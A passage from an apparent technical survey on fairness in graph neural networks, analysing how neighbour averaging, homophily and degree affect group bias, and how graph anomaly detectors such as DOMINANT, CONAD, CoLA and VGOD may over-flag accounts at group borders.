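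The theorem concerns this bound, which is loose when groups differ little. For d = 0.5, the true mutual information is about 0.030, half the bound. But with equal groups and equal noise, both quantities rise and fall with d, so a change that raises one also raises the other. *FairSIN* (2024) measures leakage by the conditional entropy of the sensitive attribute, which is the uncertainty that remains after seeing a node's description. Since the group sizes are fixed, a fall in that entropy means an equal rise in mutual information.

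The preprint then describes a random graph with four parameters: the number of nodes n, the edge density ρ (the probability that a random pair has an edge), the sensitive homophily h and the group share c. Edges form independently. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an edge for a same-group pair, p, and for a different-group pair, q:

p = ρh / (c² + (1 − c)²)  and  q = ρ(1 − h) / (2c(1 − c))

The denominators are the shares of same-group and different-group pairs that chance produces, so p and q already correct for group size.

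With n₀ and n₁ nodes in the two groups, a typical group 0 node averages over ζ₀ = (n₀ − 1)p + 1 + n₁q nodes, counting itself. A typical group 1 node averages over ζ₁ = (n₁ − 1)p + 1 + n₀q. Group 0 makes up a share ν₀ = ((n₀ − 1)p + 1)/ζ₀ of the first average and ν₁ = n₀q/ζ₁ of the second. Averaging multiplies the distance between the group means by ν₀ − ν₁ and divides the variances by ζ₀ and ζ₁. If the features follow bell curves with the same covariance in both groups, the bound rises whenever

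(ν₀ − ν₁)² · min(ζ₀, ζ₁) > 1

The preprint's main text and its proof give conflicting subscripts for these quantities. The formulas here follow the steps of the proof and also correct a misprint in ν₁.

For two equal groups, ζ₀ and ζ₁ are both about k + 1, where k = ρn is the average degree, and the condition becomes (1 + k(2h − 1))²/(k + 1) > 1. This is the earlier formula for averaging with a self-loop. The condition is exact here, so the bound falls when the condition fails. With unequal groups the condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the two averages then have different amounts of noise, and that difference can also reveal the group.

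With ten neighbours and equal groups, averaging reduces group information for every h between about 0.28 and 0.62. This range includes graphs with clear same-group preference, where researchers had commonly assumed that message passing strengthens bias. The preprint set out to correct that assumption. Averaging increases group information when h is above 0.62 or below 0.28, although the preprint discusses only the high end.

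The condition also yields predictions about the other three parameters:

- Larger graphs amplify bias more at a given density, because each node then has more neighbours. If the average degree stays the same, size alone changes almost nothing.
- Denser graphs amplify more, for the same reason.
- Balanced groups amplify more at a given h. With ten neighbours and h = 0.8, the left side of the condition is 4.5 for equal groups. With a 13 percent minority it is only 0.17, because chance alone already gives an h of 0.77.

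To test the predictions, the researchers generated random graphs. Most had 10,000 nodes and a density of one in a thousand, or about ten neighbours per node. The two groups' features were 1.4 standard deviations apart. The researchers compared demographic parity before and after one round of averaging and found that it worsened more with higher h, higher density, more nodes and more balanced groups, as predicted.

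The proof calls for caution on real data because it approximates the averaged features as normally distributed and ignores the extra noise from chance differences in neighbourhood make-up. It also covers only one round of averaging and assumes independent edges, which rules out the many triangles found in friendship networks.

### When the gap in means is the only measure

Some theoretical results measure bias only by the distance between the two groups' average descriptions. By that measure, averaging never increases bias, since |2h − 1| cannot exceed 1. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* (2022) proves an upper bound on this distance that depends on homophily and the initial feature difference, and concludes that lower homophily reduces bias by bringing the groups closer together. In the derivation above, that holds only down to about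 h = 0.5. Below that, the distance grows again, with the groups' positions swapped.

*Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* gives an upper bound on the demographic parity gap in the decisions of a two-layer network that uses the paper's modified averaging. The bound is a multiple of the distance between group means, plus the largest deviation of any node's features from the overall average multiplied by a constant of at least 10. The bound therefore stays far above zero even when the group means coincide, so a small distance between them is only weak evidence that the gap is small.

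The whole bound also scales with the size of the model's learned weights. Averaging shrinks all the numbers, but training can enlarge the weights to compensate. A gap that is small, but larger than the noise, then becomes a large gap in the predictions, which is a reason to look at the ratio of the gap to the noise.

### Graph networks against models that ignore edges

In *Say No to the Discrimination*, Dai and Wang (2020) ran an early and influential comparison of four models on the two Pokec samples and the NBA graph. On Pokec, the models predicted a user's field of work, and on the NBA graph, whether a player earned more than the median. The first model was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that uses only a person's own features. The second was the same network with extra inputs from DeepWalk, which gives nodes similar coordinates if random walks along the edges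 often visit them together. The other two were a graph convolutional network (GCN) and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Accuracy is in percent and the gaps are in percentage points, both averaged over five runs.

| Graph | Measure | MLP | MLP with DeepWalk | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | Accuracy | 65.3 | 68.6 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
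| | Demographic parity gap | 3.8 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| | Equal opportunity gap | 2.2 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| Pokec-n | Accuracy | 63.1 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 70.3 |
| | Demographic parity gap | 3.3 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| | Equal opportunity gap | 7.1 | 9.9 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| NBA | Accuracy | 63.6 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 71.9 |
| | Demographic parity gap | 6.0 | 10.9 | 7.9 | 10.2 |
| | Equal opportunity gap | 6.1 | 8.8 | 17.8 | 15.9 |

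On Pokec, the GCN's demographic parity gap was 2.5 to 3 times that of the edge-free model. On the NBA graph, the demographic parity gap rose from 6.0 for the edge-free model to 7.9 for the GCN, which is no larger than the variation between runs, but the equal opportunity gap almost tripled.

The random-graph condition predicts this direction. Dai and Wang report that the larger group outnumbers the smaller by 1.84 to 1 on Pokec-z and by 2.77 to 1 on the NBA graph. With these ratios, the homophily and the average degree, the left side of the formula is about 8 or 15 for Pokec-z and 2 or 4 for NBA, depending on whether the published edge counts list each tie once or in both directions. All four values exceed 1, and those for Pokec-z exceed it by much more.

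The comparison does not prove that averaging caused the whole increase. The GCN was also five to eight points more accurate. If people in the two regions tend to work in different fields, a model that predicts the field better will show a larger parity gap even if it learns nothing else about region. The DeepWalk column suggests that edges can also widen the gap without averaging. DeepWalk never averages features over neighbours, yet its parity gap was about twice the edge-free model's on all three graphs. The coordinates it computes from the edges already place the groups in different areas.

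Jiang and colleagues later found a smaller effect on the same graphs, training with 4,000 to 5,000 labelled Pokec users instead of 500. The GCN's parity gap was 3.25 points on Pokec-z and 3.48 on Pokec-n, against 1.61 and 1.53 for the edge-free model. That is still about double, although on Pokec-z the difference is smaller than the spread between runs. On the NBA graph, the gap was 22.4 for the edge-free model and 23.7 for the GCN, so almost all of the bias was already in the players' own features. Jiang and colleagues state that many graph networks do worse than the edge-free model on all three datasets, but in their NBA results three of these networks have smaller equal opportunity gaps than the edge-free model, and their parity gaps differ from its gap by less than the variation between runs.

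These numbers depend heavily on the setup: the same kind of edge-free model got 6.0 in one paper and 22.4 in the other on the same 403 players. The two papers used different numbers of features and labels, and a test set of one or two hundred players is small. The standard GCN's parity gap on Pokec-n varies similarly. It was 9.6 points in 2020, 3.48 in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, 2.83 in the 2026 study of graph diffusion models from the previous section, and 1.56 in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

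Across the five graphs in those last measurements, the GCN's parity gap was 14.68 on Income (census records, with race as the sensitive attribute), 9.50 on NBA, 6.45 on German, 3.45 on Credit and 1.56 on Pokec-n. Pokec-n had the smallest gap even though it has the strongest homophily of the graphs for which homophily is known. Ranking graphs by homophily therefore does not rank them by unfairness, because the size of the feature difference and the link between group and label also matter. Lu and colleagues did not include an edge-free model, so their results cannot show how much of each gap came from the edges.

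One of their experiments comes closer to testing the mechanism. They trained a network with a fairness penalty, with and without a filter that weakened or dropped many same-group edges, choosing those that touch a high-degree node or belong to a triangle. With the filter, the parity gap fell from 9.20 to 2.29 on NBA and from 1.42 to 1.11 on Pokec-n. The gap grew slightly on German, Credit and Income, where researchers drew the edges between similar records.

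A control run filtered the same number of edges at random. Its gap on NBA was 7.43, so choosing same-group edges seems to have mattered there, at least in a graph this small. On Pokec-n the control reached 1.06, as good as the targeted version. These results support the idea that same-group edges carry bias in one of the two real networks. Qian, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, argue that much of the evidence on fair graph learning comes from poorly constructed semi-synthetic datasets, which makes the weak results on the similarity graphs harder to interpret as evidence for or against the idea.

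Attackers have also inferred people's hidden attributes from the node descriptions that trained graph models produce, as *Taipan* (Song and Palanisamy, 2026) recounts.

### Sums, attention and keeping the node separate

The analysis so far assumed a plain average. A network that sums neighbours' values instead multiplies both the gap between groups and the noise by k, so it separates the groups equally well when every node has the same degree. When degrees differ between groups, the sum carries group information even if the features do not. Suppose the feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and minority members have six neighbours while majority members have eight, roughly as in the US high schools of the previous section. The sums then centre on 6 and 8, and an observer could guess a node's group correctly about 65 percent of the time if the groups were of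 equal size. *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (2024) analyses an aggregator of this kind, and its result depends on a node's degree as well as the make-up of the node's neighbourhood.

The normalisation of Kipf and Welling lies between a sum and an average. If all of a node's neighbours have similar degrees, the node's new value grows with the square root of its own degree. If one group tends to have more neighbours than another, the difference therefore still shows in the new values, though less than with a sum.

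Attention changes the effective share of same-group neighbours. A GAT scores each neighbour from the features of both nodes and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. If a node has k = 10 neighbours and six are from its own group (h = 0.6), a plain average gives k(2h − 1)² = 0.4, so separation shrinks. If the network gives each same-group neighbour twice the weight of the others, that group receives 75 percent of the total weight. These unequal weights reduce noise about as much as 9.1 equally weighted neighbours would, so the result is 9.1 × 0.5² = 2.3 and separation grows. Attention could equally favour the other group and hide membership. Training adjusts the weights to help predict the label, without regard to fairness.

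Attention has not consistently reduced the gaps between groups. In the 2020 comparison, the GAT had slightly smaller gaps than the GCN on both Pokec samples. In the 2026 measurements, its parity gap was larger than the GCN's on all five graphs, although the difference on Credit was only 0.02 points. Lu and colleagues also tested a graph transformer, in which every node can attend to distant nodes as well as neighbours. It was the most accurate of the three standard models on all five graphs, but it had the largest parity gap on three of them, including Income, where its gap was 22.49 and the GCN's was 14.68.

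Other networks keep a node's own features separate from its neighbours' average and learn separate weights for the two. An observer who sees both parts can infer the node's group at least as well as one who sees only the mixture. The best combination separates the groups by d√(1 + k(2h − 1)²), which is never less than the original d. By the mutual-information measure, these networks therefore leak at least as much as averaging networks. However, they can ignore the neighbours, whereas an averaging network that needs a person's own features to predict the label must also use the neighbours' features, with the same weight.

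Loveland, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods*, compared the two designs. The averaging models were a GCN, a GAT and SGC, a simplified GCN. The models that keep a node's own description separate were GraphSAGE, which joins that description to a summary of the node's neighbours, and three related models. They generated graphs of 1,000 nodes and 10,000 edges in which the label was independent of the group, and gave each node two features that encode the group with a strength e between 0 and 1.

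When e fell from 1 to 0.25, the averaging models stayed about as unfair as before, while the self-separating models were fairer throughout. The derivation suggests that averaging made up for the weaker features. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the group means lie e on either side of zero, an observer could correctly guess the group from the raw features 92 percent of the time at e = 1 and 64 percent at e = 0.25. One round of averaging over 20 neighbours with h = 0.9 raises the second figure to about 90 percent, almost as high as the first. Deleting or blurring a sensitive attribute may therefore achieve little in a strongly sorted graph if faint traces of it remain in other columns.

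On real data the advantage was less uniform. Averaged over each family of models, the results were:

| Graph | Design | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n | Averaging | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Pokec-n | Self-separating | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| NBA | Averaging | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| NBA | Self-separating | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The self-separating models were more accurate and had smaller parity gaps on both graphs, but their equal opportunity gap on NBA was nearly twice as large. Loveland and colleagues consider the NBA graph too small for firm conclusions about fairness. The DeepWalk model of 2020 also kept a person's own features separate from the edge information, yet it had larger gaps than the edge-free model on every graph. A separate channel for the neighbours limits bias only when using that channel does not help the network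 fit the training labels.

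## Why the effect depends on a node's own neighbourhood

The formulas in the previous section use the same share h of same-group neighbours for every node. In real networks this share, called the node's local homophily, varies from node to node, and h is its average, weighted by each node's number of neighbours.

### Two graphs with the same h

The two graphs below each have 100 accounts, 80 in a majority group and 20 in a minority. Each account has ten contacts, which makes 500 edges per graph. In both graphs, 80 edges cross between the groups, so h is 420/500 = 0.84. The last column gives the average of a feature over each account's neighbours. The feature averages 0 in the majority and 1 in the minority, and the table ignores random variation.

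| Graph | Accounts | Same-group contacts out of ten | Feature after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 80 majority | 9 | 0.1 |
| Mixed | 20 minority | 6 | 0.6 |
| Divided | 80 majority | 9 | 0.1 |
| Divided | 12 minority | 10 | 1.0 |
| Divided | 8 minority | 0 | 0.0 |

The usual summaries are identical for the two graphs. In both, minority members have 60 percent same-group contacts on average, the index that corrects for chance is 0.5, and the group averages differ by 0.5 after one round of averaging. But in the divided graph, eight minority members end up with a value of 0.0, which is further from the minority's original average than the majority's value of 0.1. A model that relies on the averaged feature would mistake these eight, 40 percent of the minority, for majority members.

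Peel, Delvenne and Lambiotte (2017), in *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks*, built five networks, each with 40 nodes and 160 edges. Exactly half the edges joined nodes of the same type, so overall homophily was at chance level, but in four networks the nodes fell into clusters with different local homophily. They found similar variation in early Facebook data from 100 US universities. Four universities had nearly the same overall index for sorting by dormitory, about 0.13, but the distribution of individual students' values differed between them. The students with the most same-dormitory friends were mainly first-years, who formed a cluster with looser ties to everyone else.

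Variation between people can also reveal group membership when h is at chance. Suppose a network has equal numbers of women and men. Half of each group have 80 percent women among their friends, and the other half have 80 percent men. Then h is 0.5, and one round of averaging leaves no gap between women and men. But women's friends are mostly people with mostly female friends, so 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of women's friends' friends are women. For men, the share is 32 percent. A second round of averaging therefore restores 36 percent of the original gap, but the formula with a single h predicts no gap.

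Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, found more variation than chance would produce in all 97 college networks they studied. The variation was milder than in this example, and at Amherst College it would restore only about 4 percent of the gap. Still, across the colleges, predicting a student's gender from friends of friends worked considerably better than from friends.

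### Neighbours who share the group but not the label

Loveland and colleagues also examined which nodes the gaps affected. They generated graphs with five levels of label homophily and five of sensitive homophily, from 0.1 to 0.9. A new node attached to an existing one with probability proportional to the product of the existing node's degree, a factor for the pair's groups and a factor for their labels. In one version the label was independent of the group, and in another, group membership made a particular label three times as likely. They then sorted the test nodes into bins of width 0.2 by local label homophily and local sensitive homophily, and measured the gaps within each bin.

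The self-separating networks were fairer and more accurate in nearly every type of neighbourhood, and their advantage was greatest where almost all neighbours came from one group, whether the node's own or the other. Averaging did the most harm where the two kinds of homophily differed, widening the demographic parity gap by 18 percent and the equal opportunity gap by 35 percent, possibly because neighbours who share a node's group but not its label strengthen the group signal and weaken the label signal.

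The comparison between designs is more reliable than the size of the gaps. Each graph had about 250 test nodes across up to 25 types of neighbourhood, and in samples this small, chance alone produces absolute gaps well above zero even for an unbiased model. The node features also contained no information about the label, whereas real features usually help predict it.

The Pokec graph showed a similar pattern. For about 98.5 percent of its users, more than 60 percent of their contacts are from the same region, and the two designs began to differ in fairness among users who shared a label with fewer than 40 percent of their contacts. Loveland and colleagues warn that a group fairness measure for the whole graph can therefore improve while people in some positions are still treated unequally.

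### When test nodes differ from training nodes

*Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, a later paper by Loveland and Koutra, attributes such gaps to a mismatch between training and test nodes. A node's local homophily is the share of its neighbours that have the same label as it does. A network fits its weights to the neighbourhoods common in its training data, so a test node with unusual local homophily is out-of-distribution, meaning it differs systematically from those examples.

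Their theorem concerns a network that adds up the features of a node and its d neighbours. In the training data, every node's label matches its group, so the network cannot separate the two. The theorem compares two test nodes from different groups that have the same label, degree and local homophily hₜ. It also assumes that edges follow label and group together, so a single number h describes both in training. Up to a constant, the difference between the two nodes' expected scores for the correct label is

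(1 + d(2hₜ − 1)) / (1 + d(2h − 1))

The constant is zero only if the features do not encode the group. With ten neighbours and h = 0.8, the ratio is 1 for a test node with the usual hₜ of 0.8, 1.57 at hₜ = 1, 0.14 at 0.5 and −0.71 at 0.2. When hₜ differs from h, the network applies its weights to a sum of a different size from the one they fit. When the ratio is negative, the sum has the opposite sign, so the network tends to predict the wrong label and the disadvantage moves to the other group.

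Loveland and Koutra conclude that a gap appears when local homophily departs from the training level and grows with the distance. The formula supports a weaker claim, because a gap exists even when hₜ equals h, and in this example the gap is smaller at every hₜ between 0.1 and 0.8 than at hₜ = h.

They assembled three graphs with a wide range of local homophily. Tolokers-Fair covers workers on a crowdsourcing platform, and the other two cover users of Facebook and Pokec. They split each graph twice, once at random and once so that common levels of local homophily fell mostly in the training set and rare levels mostly in the test set. The table shows how far apart the training and test distributions were in the shifted split, and how much the demographic parity gap changed from the random split, averaged over seven networks.

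| Graph | Prediction | Sensitive attribute | Label homophily | Distance between training and test | Change in gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB-Penn94-Fair | Student's major | Gender | 0.39 | 0.037 | −3.4 |
| Tolokers-Fair | Ban from the platform | English or other language | 0.58 | 0.082 | +8.6 |
| Pokec-Fair | Occupation | Gender | 0.38 | 0.179 | +13.6 |

Larger distances went with larger increases, but three graphs that also differ in task, size and attribute cannot establish a general relationship.

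The paper's headline figure, a rise in unfairness of up to 24 percent, comes from a fairness-adjusted version of GraphSAGE on Pokec-Fair. The researchers subtracted an edge-free model's gap from every result. The adjusted network's gap was 70 points below the edge-free model's on the random split and 46 points below it on the shifted split, so it remained much fairer on both. Part of the change could come from the edge-free model, if its gap differed between the two test sets. Ordinary GraphSAGE changed by almost as much, from 15 points fairer than the edge-free model on the random split to 8 points less fair on the shifted split.

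The researchers also rewired the three graphs, moving edges until local homophily matched a chosen distribution. In graphs where most neighbours shared a label, the shifted split widened the gap by 8.8 points on average, and by 30 points in the worst case. In graphs where most neighbours had different labels, it narrowed the gap by 5.4 points. The theorem does not explain this difference, because with ten neighbours it gives a larger gap for unusual nodes in the second kind of graph than in the first.

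### Rare neighbourhoods or mixed ones

*Disentangling Homophily and Rarity* (Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) tested whether graph networks misclassify nodes because their neighbourhoods are rare or because their neighbours' labels differ from their own. The preregistered study compared six graph networks and an edge-free model on five datasets, measuring accuracy rather than fairness between groups.

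In the two datasets where neighbours usually share a label, every model did worse on nodes whose neighbours mostly had other labels, and the edge-free model did better on these nodes than any graph network. In the three datasets where neighbours usually have different labels, the rare nodes with same-label neighbours were not clearly harder to classify, and in one dataset every model did better on them. *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) instead predicts lower accuracy for nodes whose neighbourhoods depart from the graph's usual pattern in either direction. The newer results suggest that having different-label neighbours matters more than having an unusual neighbourhood, which fits the asymmetry that Loveland and Koutra found in the rewired graphs.

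Ness and colleagues also checked whether averaging had destroyed the information needed to classify the rare nodes. They froze the averaging layers and retrained only the layers that turn node descriptions into predictions. In 13 of the 17 combinations of model and dataset with statistically significant results, this achieved more than 70 percent of the improvement from full retraining, so in those cases much of the useful information was still in the descriptions. When results on the rare nodes improved, results on the other nodes often got worse.

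### Number of contacts and position

Graph neural networks also tend to make more errors on people with few contacts. In *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024) prove an upper limit on the probability of misclassifying a node. The limit is lower when the node's neighbours indicate the correct class more strongly and when the node has more, and more varied, neighbours. In a network with one round of averaging, the number of neighbours enters the formula as 1/(1 + 1/degree), and a higher value lowers the limit. The value is 0.50 for someone with one contact and 0.91 for someone with ten.

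A group with fewer contacts than another may therefore face more errors, even if its members' contacts are equally mixed. The effect can be small. In the US high school example, the term is 0.86 for students with six friends and 0.89 for those with eight. Distance from the centre of a network also matters. *Marginal Nodes Matter* (2023) reports worse predictions for people at the periphery of several graphs.

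### Structural bias in link prediction

Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, studied such features together in link prediction, the task of recommending new contacts. They used 14 measures of how the groups' positions differ, including homophily, the number of contacts, how densely a person's contacts connect to one another, closeness to the rest of the network, and how easily information reaches each group.

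One measure, heterogeneity, is 1 when a node's neighbours are split evenly between the two groups and 0 when they all belong to one group. In the earlier example, every minority member scores 0.8 in the mixed graph and 0 in the divided graph, while majority members score 0.2 in both. The minority therefore has more varied neighbours than the majority in the mixed graph but less varied neighbours in the divided graph, although h is the same in both. However, a minority member scores 0 whether all its neighbours are in the minority or all are in the majority.

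The researchers generated 1,024 artificial graphs for each of three settings, modelled on political blogs, Facebook friendships and scientific collaborations. Within each setting, they varied the relative size of the groups and how strongly nodes linked to others in their own group. For three standard recommenders, the 14 measures together explained more than 90 percent of the variation in fairness between graphs. Homophily alone accounted for 81 to 97 percent of that explanatory power.

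After adjusting statistically for homophily, they still found that greater inequality in heterogeneity, in the distribution of contacts and in information flow went with larger parity gaps, including for methods designed to be fair. The associations with equal opportunity changed direction between methods and settings. Because only two settings of the generator varied, much of the remaining association may reflect group size. The experiment shows that homophily alone is not enough to predict fairness, but it does not cleanly isolate the effect of each measure.

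These results transfer only partly to scoring individual people. A link predictor scores pairs, and its parity gap compares same-group pairs with mixed pairs. Homophily is the same comparison made on existing edges, so it strongly influences the predictions, as expected. A detector scores one person at a time, and its gaps also depend on how anomalies are distributed across groups. Marey and colleagues suggest that their approach applies to node classification but did not test it. The general finding probably carries over, since the node classification studies above also found effects of degree and neighbourhood make-up, but the ranking of the 14 measures may not.

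Anomalies are rare, so most of their neighbours are normal and their label homophily is usually low, whatever their demographic group. *Alleviating Structural Distribution Shift in Graph Anomaly Detection* (2024) reports that their label homophily can also change between training and test data, because of the passage of time and the preferences of the experts who label the cases. A supervised detector can therefore be affected by the mismatch that Loveland and Koutra describe. An unsupervised detector that trains on the same graph it scores has no split between training and test data, but it still learns mainly from the common kinds of neighbourhood.

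### Equal averages and errors at the border

Suppose each of two groups has 50 normal accounts, of which 40 have mostly same-group contacts and 10 are at the border with the other group. In each group, a detector wrongly flags one of the 40 and five of the 10. Both groups then have a false-positive rate of 12 percent (6/50), so the gap between them is zero, but the rate is 50 percent for border accounts and 2.5 percent for the others. Such errors are plausible because a detector may treat an account's difference from its neighbours as a sign of an anomaly.

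An auditor could find this pattern by comparing error rates at different levels of local homophily within each group. This requires knowing the group of each account and its neighbours, and small groups may have too few border accounts for a reliable estimate.

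## How a detector turns a neighbourhood into an anomaly score

Unsupervised detectors treat a mismatch with neighbours as a sign of an anomaly, which puts accounts at the border between two groups at risk of being wrongly flagged. A contextual outlier, which *Spectral Autoencoder for Anomaly Detection in Attributed Networks* (2019) calls a "community anomaly", is defined by such a mismatch. *Revisiting Graph Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2023) gives the usual reasoning, which is that normal nodes tend to be consistent with their neighbours and are therefore easier to reconstruct. This works well for detecting a compromised computer on an office network, but badly for a person whose contacts mostly belong to another demographic group.

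Neo and colleagues tested four detectors for bias: DOMINANT, CONAD, CoLA and VGOD. These detectors make the comparison in different ways, and a toy model makes them easier to compare. In the model, an account's only feature is its group, +1 or −1, and nobody has done anything wrong. The variable h is the share of an account's contacts who belong to its own group. Results from the toy model are illustrations, not measurements.

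### DOMINANT: rebuilding features and edges

DOMINANT, introduced in 2019, takes the adjacency matrix and the feature table as input. According to *LLM-Powered Text-Attributed Graph Anomaly Detection via Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025), a two-layer graph convolutional network compresses each account into a short list of numbers, z. A further graph convolution tries to rebuild the account's features from these lists, and the dot product of two accounts' lists predicts whether they share an edge. Training adjusts the weights to make the total error as small as possible. *A Comprehensive Survey on Graph Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2021) writes the score of account i as

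score(i) = (1 − α) ‖aᵢ − âᵢ‖ + α ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖

Here aᵢ is the account's row in the adjacency matrix, xᵢ is its row of features, and the hats mark the rebuilt versions. The double bars stand for the square root of the summed squared differences, and α sets the balance between the two errors.

Suppose the network in the toy model reconstructs each account's value as the mean of its neighbours' values. An account in the +1 group with a share h of same-group contacts gets the value h − (1 − h) = 2h − 1. Its true value is 1, so the squared error is 4(1 − h)². This is 0.04 for an account with 90 percent same-group contacts and 1.96 for an account with 30 percent. The second error is 49 times the first, although the two accounts behave identically. DOMINANT's score uses the square root of this error, which reduces the factor to 7 but does not change the ranking.

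A real graph convolution also includes the account's own value and multiplies the result by a learned weight. Suppose nearly everyone has ten contacts, nine of them from their own group, and the convolution averages the eleven values equally. A weight of 11/9 then reconstructs these typical accounts exactly. An account with three same-group contacts out of ten has a squared error of 1.78, while an account with ten has an error of 0.05. After training, any unusual mix of contacts raises the error, but a shortage of same-group contacts raises it far more than a surplus. Real accounts have many other features, so group-related ones contribute only part of the error.

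The edge error adds a second comparison, between an account's actual edges and the model's predicted edge probabilities. Suppose there are 100 accounts, 50 in each group, and the model predicts an edge with probability 0.20 for same-group pairs and 0.02 for mixed pairs. Replacing one same-group contact with a contact from the other group raises an account's squared edge error by 2(0.20 − 0.02) = 0.36. After taking the square root, the edge error is 2.99 for an account with ten same-group contacts and one from the other group, and 3.39 for an account with three same-group contacts and eight from the other group.

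But an account with the usual mix and twice as many contacts, 20 and 2, has an error of 3.99, so in this example the number of contacts matters more than the mix. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *Unsupervised Graph Outlier Detection*, using standard tests where researchers plant outliers by fully connecting small sets of random nodes. On all three citation networks they used, ranking nodes by their number of edges detected these outliers better than DOMINANT did. The two parts of the score can therefore work against each other. If majority members have more contacts, as in the US high schools, their edge errors may be higher even though their feature errors are lower.

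Chang and colleagues argue that rebuilding edges brings the bias in the graph's structure into the score, and their detector scores only the error in the rebuilt features. In the toy model, dropping the edge error does not remove 4(1 − h)², because the network still rebuilds features from neighbours.

The version of *DOMINANT* in PyGOD, a software library for outlier detection, weights the two errors equally by default. It also labels the highest-scoring 10 percent of accounts as anomalies by default, even on a platform with no offenders.

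When the minority is small, the gap in flag rates can be severe even if nobody prefers their own group. Suppose 13 of the 100 accounts belong to a minority and edges form at random. About 13 percent of a minority member's contacts are then from the same group, compared with about 87 percent for a majority member. Their squared feature errors are 3.03 and 0.07, respectively. If the detector used only this error, all ten flags would go to minority members, giving a demographic parity gap of 77 percentage points.

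This way of scoring is still in use. *FoundAna* (2026), a model designed to detect anomalies across many different graphs, combines errors in rebuilt features and edges into its score.

### CONAD: training on artificial anomalies

CONAD, from 2022, keeps the rebuilding step but adds artificial anomalies to the training data. It makes an altered copy of the graph that contains four kinds:

- accounts with edges to many random others, like spammers who follow everyone
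- accounts that have lost most of their edges, like fake accounts that few people follow
- accounts whose features CONAD has replaced with those of a very dissimilar account
- accounts with some feature values scaled far up or down, like sellers with implausible prices

The same encoder processes the original and the altered graph, using attention so that neighbours can have different weights. An extra term in the training loss separates the artificial anomalies from normal accounts. One version of this term pushes an altered account's description away from its description before the change, and the other pushes it away from the descriptions of its unaltered neighbours. Both stop pushing once the distance exceeds a fixed margin. The final score is the error in rebuilding the original graph, as in DOMINANT.

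The third kind of artificial anomaly encodes the assumption about neighbours most directly. CONAD replaces an account's features with those of the least similar account in a sample from the whole graph. In the toy model with equal groups, a sample of ten has a 99.9 percent chance of including a member of the other group, so the altered account almost always switches group. Its contacts stay the same, so if 90 percent of them were in its group before the switch, only 10 percent are afterwards. A real person with 10 percent same-group contacts looks exactly like this artificial anomaly, and the encoder learns to separate such accounts from their neighbours.

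The first kind has a milder version of the same problem. Half of the random contacts it adds come from the other group, so in a strongly sorted network these accounts have both unusually mixed contacts and unusually many of them. People whose work or family ties cross group lines also have unusually mixed contacts. It is unclear how much this affects CONAD's final scores, because the artificial anomalies influence them only indirectly, through the encoder.

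### CoLA: does an account match its surroundings?

*Anomaly Detection on Attributed Networks via Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces CoLA, which trains a model to distinguish an account's real neighbourhood from another account's. This method avoids rebuilding the graph, partly because rebuilding every possible edge takes too much memory in large networks.

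For each account, CoLA collects a small set of nearby accounts by a random walk that keeps returning to the start. The account and these surroundings form a matching pair. Pairing the account with the surroundings of a different, randomly chosen account gives a mismatched pair. CoLA sets the features of each walk's starting account to zero so that the model cannot recognise the account inside its own surroundings. A graph convolutional network and an averaging step turn the surroundings into one description. The account's own features pass through the same weights, without averaging over neighbours, to give a second description. A formula compares the two descriptions and gives a match score between 0 and 1.

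After training, a normal account should get a score near 1 for its own neighbourhood and near 0 for another account's. For an anomaly, both should be near 0.5. The anomaly score is the score for the other neighbourhood minus the score for the account's own, averaged over many rounds of sampling. It is close to −1 for ideal normal accounts and close to 0 for anomalies. The detector samples repeatedly because an account with mostly ordinary contacts and a few unusual ones could pass a single check.

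CoLA needs no information about wrongdoing to learn that group membership predicts edges. Suppose there are two equal groups, 90 percent of edges are within a group, and each set of surroundings consists of one neighbour. That neighbour shares the account's group 90 percent of the time in matching pairs and 50 percent of the time in mismatched pairs. If each description is a single number, the best-fitting match scores are 0.7 for two accounts from the same group and 0.3 for two from different groups. The anomaly score is the average score for mismatched pairs, 0.5, minus the average for matching pairs. For an account with a share h of same-group contacts, this is 0.5 − [0.7h + 0.3(1 − h)] = 0.2 − 0.4h. An account with 90 percent same-group contacts therefore scores −0.16, and one with 30 percent scores +0.08.

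The paper's example of a structural anomaly involves a sensitive attribute, nationality. An American engineer has links to a German designer and a British manager, and the paper treats these links as abnormal because such people are unlikely to associate. The three people also differ in occupation, so the example does not single out nationality as the reason. But a model trained on a network where people link mostly to others of their own nationality would learn to treat a difference in nationality as a sign of a mismatch.

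### VGOD: how varied are the neighbours?

Huang and colleagues built VGOD from two separately trained models. One rebuilds features with a graph neural network and uses the squared error as its score, much like the feature part of DOMINANT. The other, the variance model, measures how much an account's neighbours differ from one another. It converts each account's features into a shorter vector, scaled to length 1, then calculates the variance of the neighbours' vectors in each dimension and adds the results. VGOD standardises each score to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the graph, then sums the two.

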